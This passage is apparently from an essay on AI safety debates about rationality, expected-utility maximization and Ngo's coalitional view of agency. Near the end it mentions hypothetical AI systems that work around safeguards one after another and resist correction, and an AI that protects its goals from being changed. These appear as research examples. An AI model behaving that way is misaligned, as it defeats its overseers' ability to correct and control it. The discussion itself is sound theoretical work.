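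Demski replied that his view was closer to "rationality is like fitness", and that his interest in the subject didn't depend on the answer. He pointed out that even AIXI depends heavily on the choice of programming language. Biologists who saw the similarities between animals would still have wanted to invent the theory of evolution, and he wants something comparable for agents.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that much could be built on an imprecise theory of rationality. He argued that people can build many layers on top of an abstraction only if it almost never fails, and that such a theory would fail too often. For example, a Python programmer can write x + y without thinking about how the machine adds numbers, but a C programmer has to remember that a large sum may overflow the space set aside for it.

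Demski answered that biologists had built the theory of kin selection on the concept of fitness. He added that computer security experts don't need an exact model of every attacker, because they look for arguments that rest on a few very likely assumptions. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system that developers build, which is at least one level removed from a theory of rationality.

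Shah seems to be right about prediction. A theory as loose as the one Demski expects might explain why capable systems tend to avoid waste, but it could hardly be used to determine whether a particular trained system has a utility function. This limitation matters little to Demski, who mainly wants to explain agency. Ngo now endorses a view very close to the realism he once criticized.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

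Shah had a more basic objection to the prediction. Take any policy π, such as that of a robot that does nothing except twitch, and score complete histories h as follows:

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ selects}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a utility function gives the robot the highest possible score for whatever it does, the robot maximizes expected utility regardless of what it believes about the world. Such a function exists for every other system too, including one that lets people switch it off. The claim that advanced AI will behave as though it maximizes expected utility therefore predicts nothing until someone restricts the utility function.

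The argument that utility maximizers are physically impossible depends on how "maximizer" is defined. None can exist if the term means a device with unlimited computing power outside the world, but everything is a maximizer if the term only requires that some utility function fit a thing's behaviour. A useful prediction needs a definition that some systems could meet, but not all.

We could require utility to depend only on the final state of the world. That would exclude the twitching robot, but it would also exclude too much else. An answer to *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* gives the example of an AI that should not kill people. This goal concerns everything that happens before the final state, since no one will be alive at the end if the universe ends in a Big Freeze. But once utility can depend on whole histories, Shah's construction applies again.

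A participant in another forum debate suggests requiring the utility function and beliefs to be simple. The prediction would then be that, together, they explain a highly capable agent's behaviour better than a simple policy does. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a charger by turning left at every corner. "Always turn left" and "get to the charger" explain its behaviour so far equally well. If someone moves the charger, a robot with the habit goes to the old place, while a robot with the goal looks for a new route.

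This version of the prediction is testable. But its proposer admits that the usual coherence arguments don't support it, since the twitching robot never loses anything by the standard of its own utility function. Simplicity also depends on the description language, as it does for AIXI.

### Coalitions instead of maximizers

In 2025 Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI, proposed a rival view of agents. He argues that expected-utility theory separates goals from beliefs, even though agents express both in the same concepts and both change when those concepts change. He wants a "scale-free" theory that describes parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries in the same terms. At every scale, an agent would be a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate.

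Ngo's example is a pair of agents, Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and want to merge into one agent. Suppose the merged agent has ten cakes to divide and maximizes a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving Alice everything scores 5.1 and an even split scores 5, so Bob gets nothing. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5, and even a tiny outside incentive could lead the merged agent to give all the cake to one of them. Ngo would rather have them agree on a procedure that neither can gain by manipulating, such as "I cut, you choose".

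One objection is that such coalitions are unstable, because the members might pick a leader at random and end up with a single utility function. Ngo replies that this wastes too much value. For example, Alice might value the chocolate half of a cake at 0.8 and the vanilla half at 0.2, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If a random leader takes the whole cake, each has an expected utility of 0.5, but if each gets their preferred half, each has 0.8. This is a good argument against picking a random leader but not against expected utility, because an agent that maximizes the equally weighted average of Alice's and Bob's utilities would choose the same split.

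Another critic points to the computable approximation of AIXI that learned several different games. It is flexible even though it keeps beliefs and goals apart. Ngo's account of embeddedness is also incomplete. He suggests that an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill could have a separate part work out the value of taking each one. The agent would choose well if these parts reasoned about each other in the right way, but he can't yet specify what the right way is.

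*Coalitional agency*, another of Ngo's essays, connects the idea to AI risk. He had argued that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals may become more systematic until each system maximizes something simple and worthless. He says that people, or the AI systems themselves, may prevent this. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps it, so an AI with many goals has a reason to protect them from being simplified away.

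### What each side would have to show

Tests of an AI system's coherence can measure different things. A researcher could ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and count how often its choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. She could also run the model repeatedly on the same task and check whether it makes the same mistake each time. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, because the first measures stated choices between short descriptions and the second measures errors on tasks. Neither test would show whether the model pursues one goal across many situations.

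To undermine the warnings about advanced AI, critics who rely on embeddedness would have to show that being part of the world makes an AI less likely to do what the warnings describe, such as gathering resources or resisting correction. The fact that no ideal maximizer exists doesn't show this. Most of Demski and Garrabrant's cases suggest the opposite. Their reward maximizer works around one safeguard after another, and their money-making subagent destroys the world for profit. To behave this way, each needs only to pursue one aim hard, even if it has no consistent ranking of everything else.

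Defenders have to state which utility functions they mean and give a reason, other than avoiding sure losses, to expect training to produce systems that fit them. When an AI deals with copies, predictors or successors of itself, they also need a way to measure how close it comes to maximizing. In simpler settings, they could start with tests like the one with the charger and see whether more capable systems are more likely to look for the new route.
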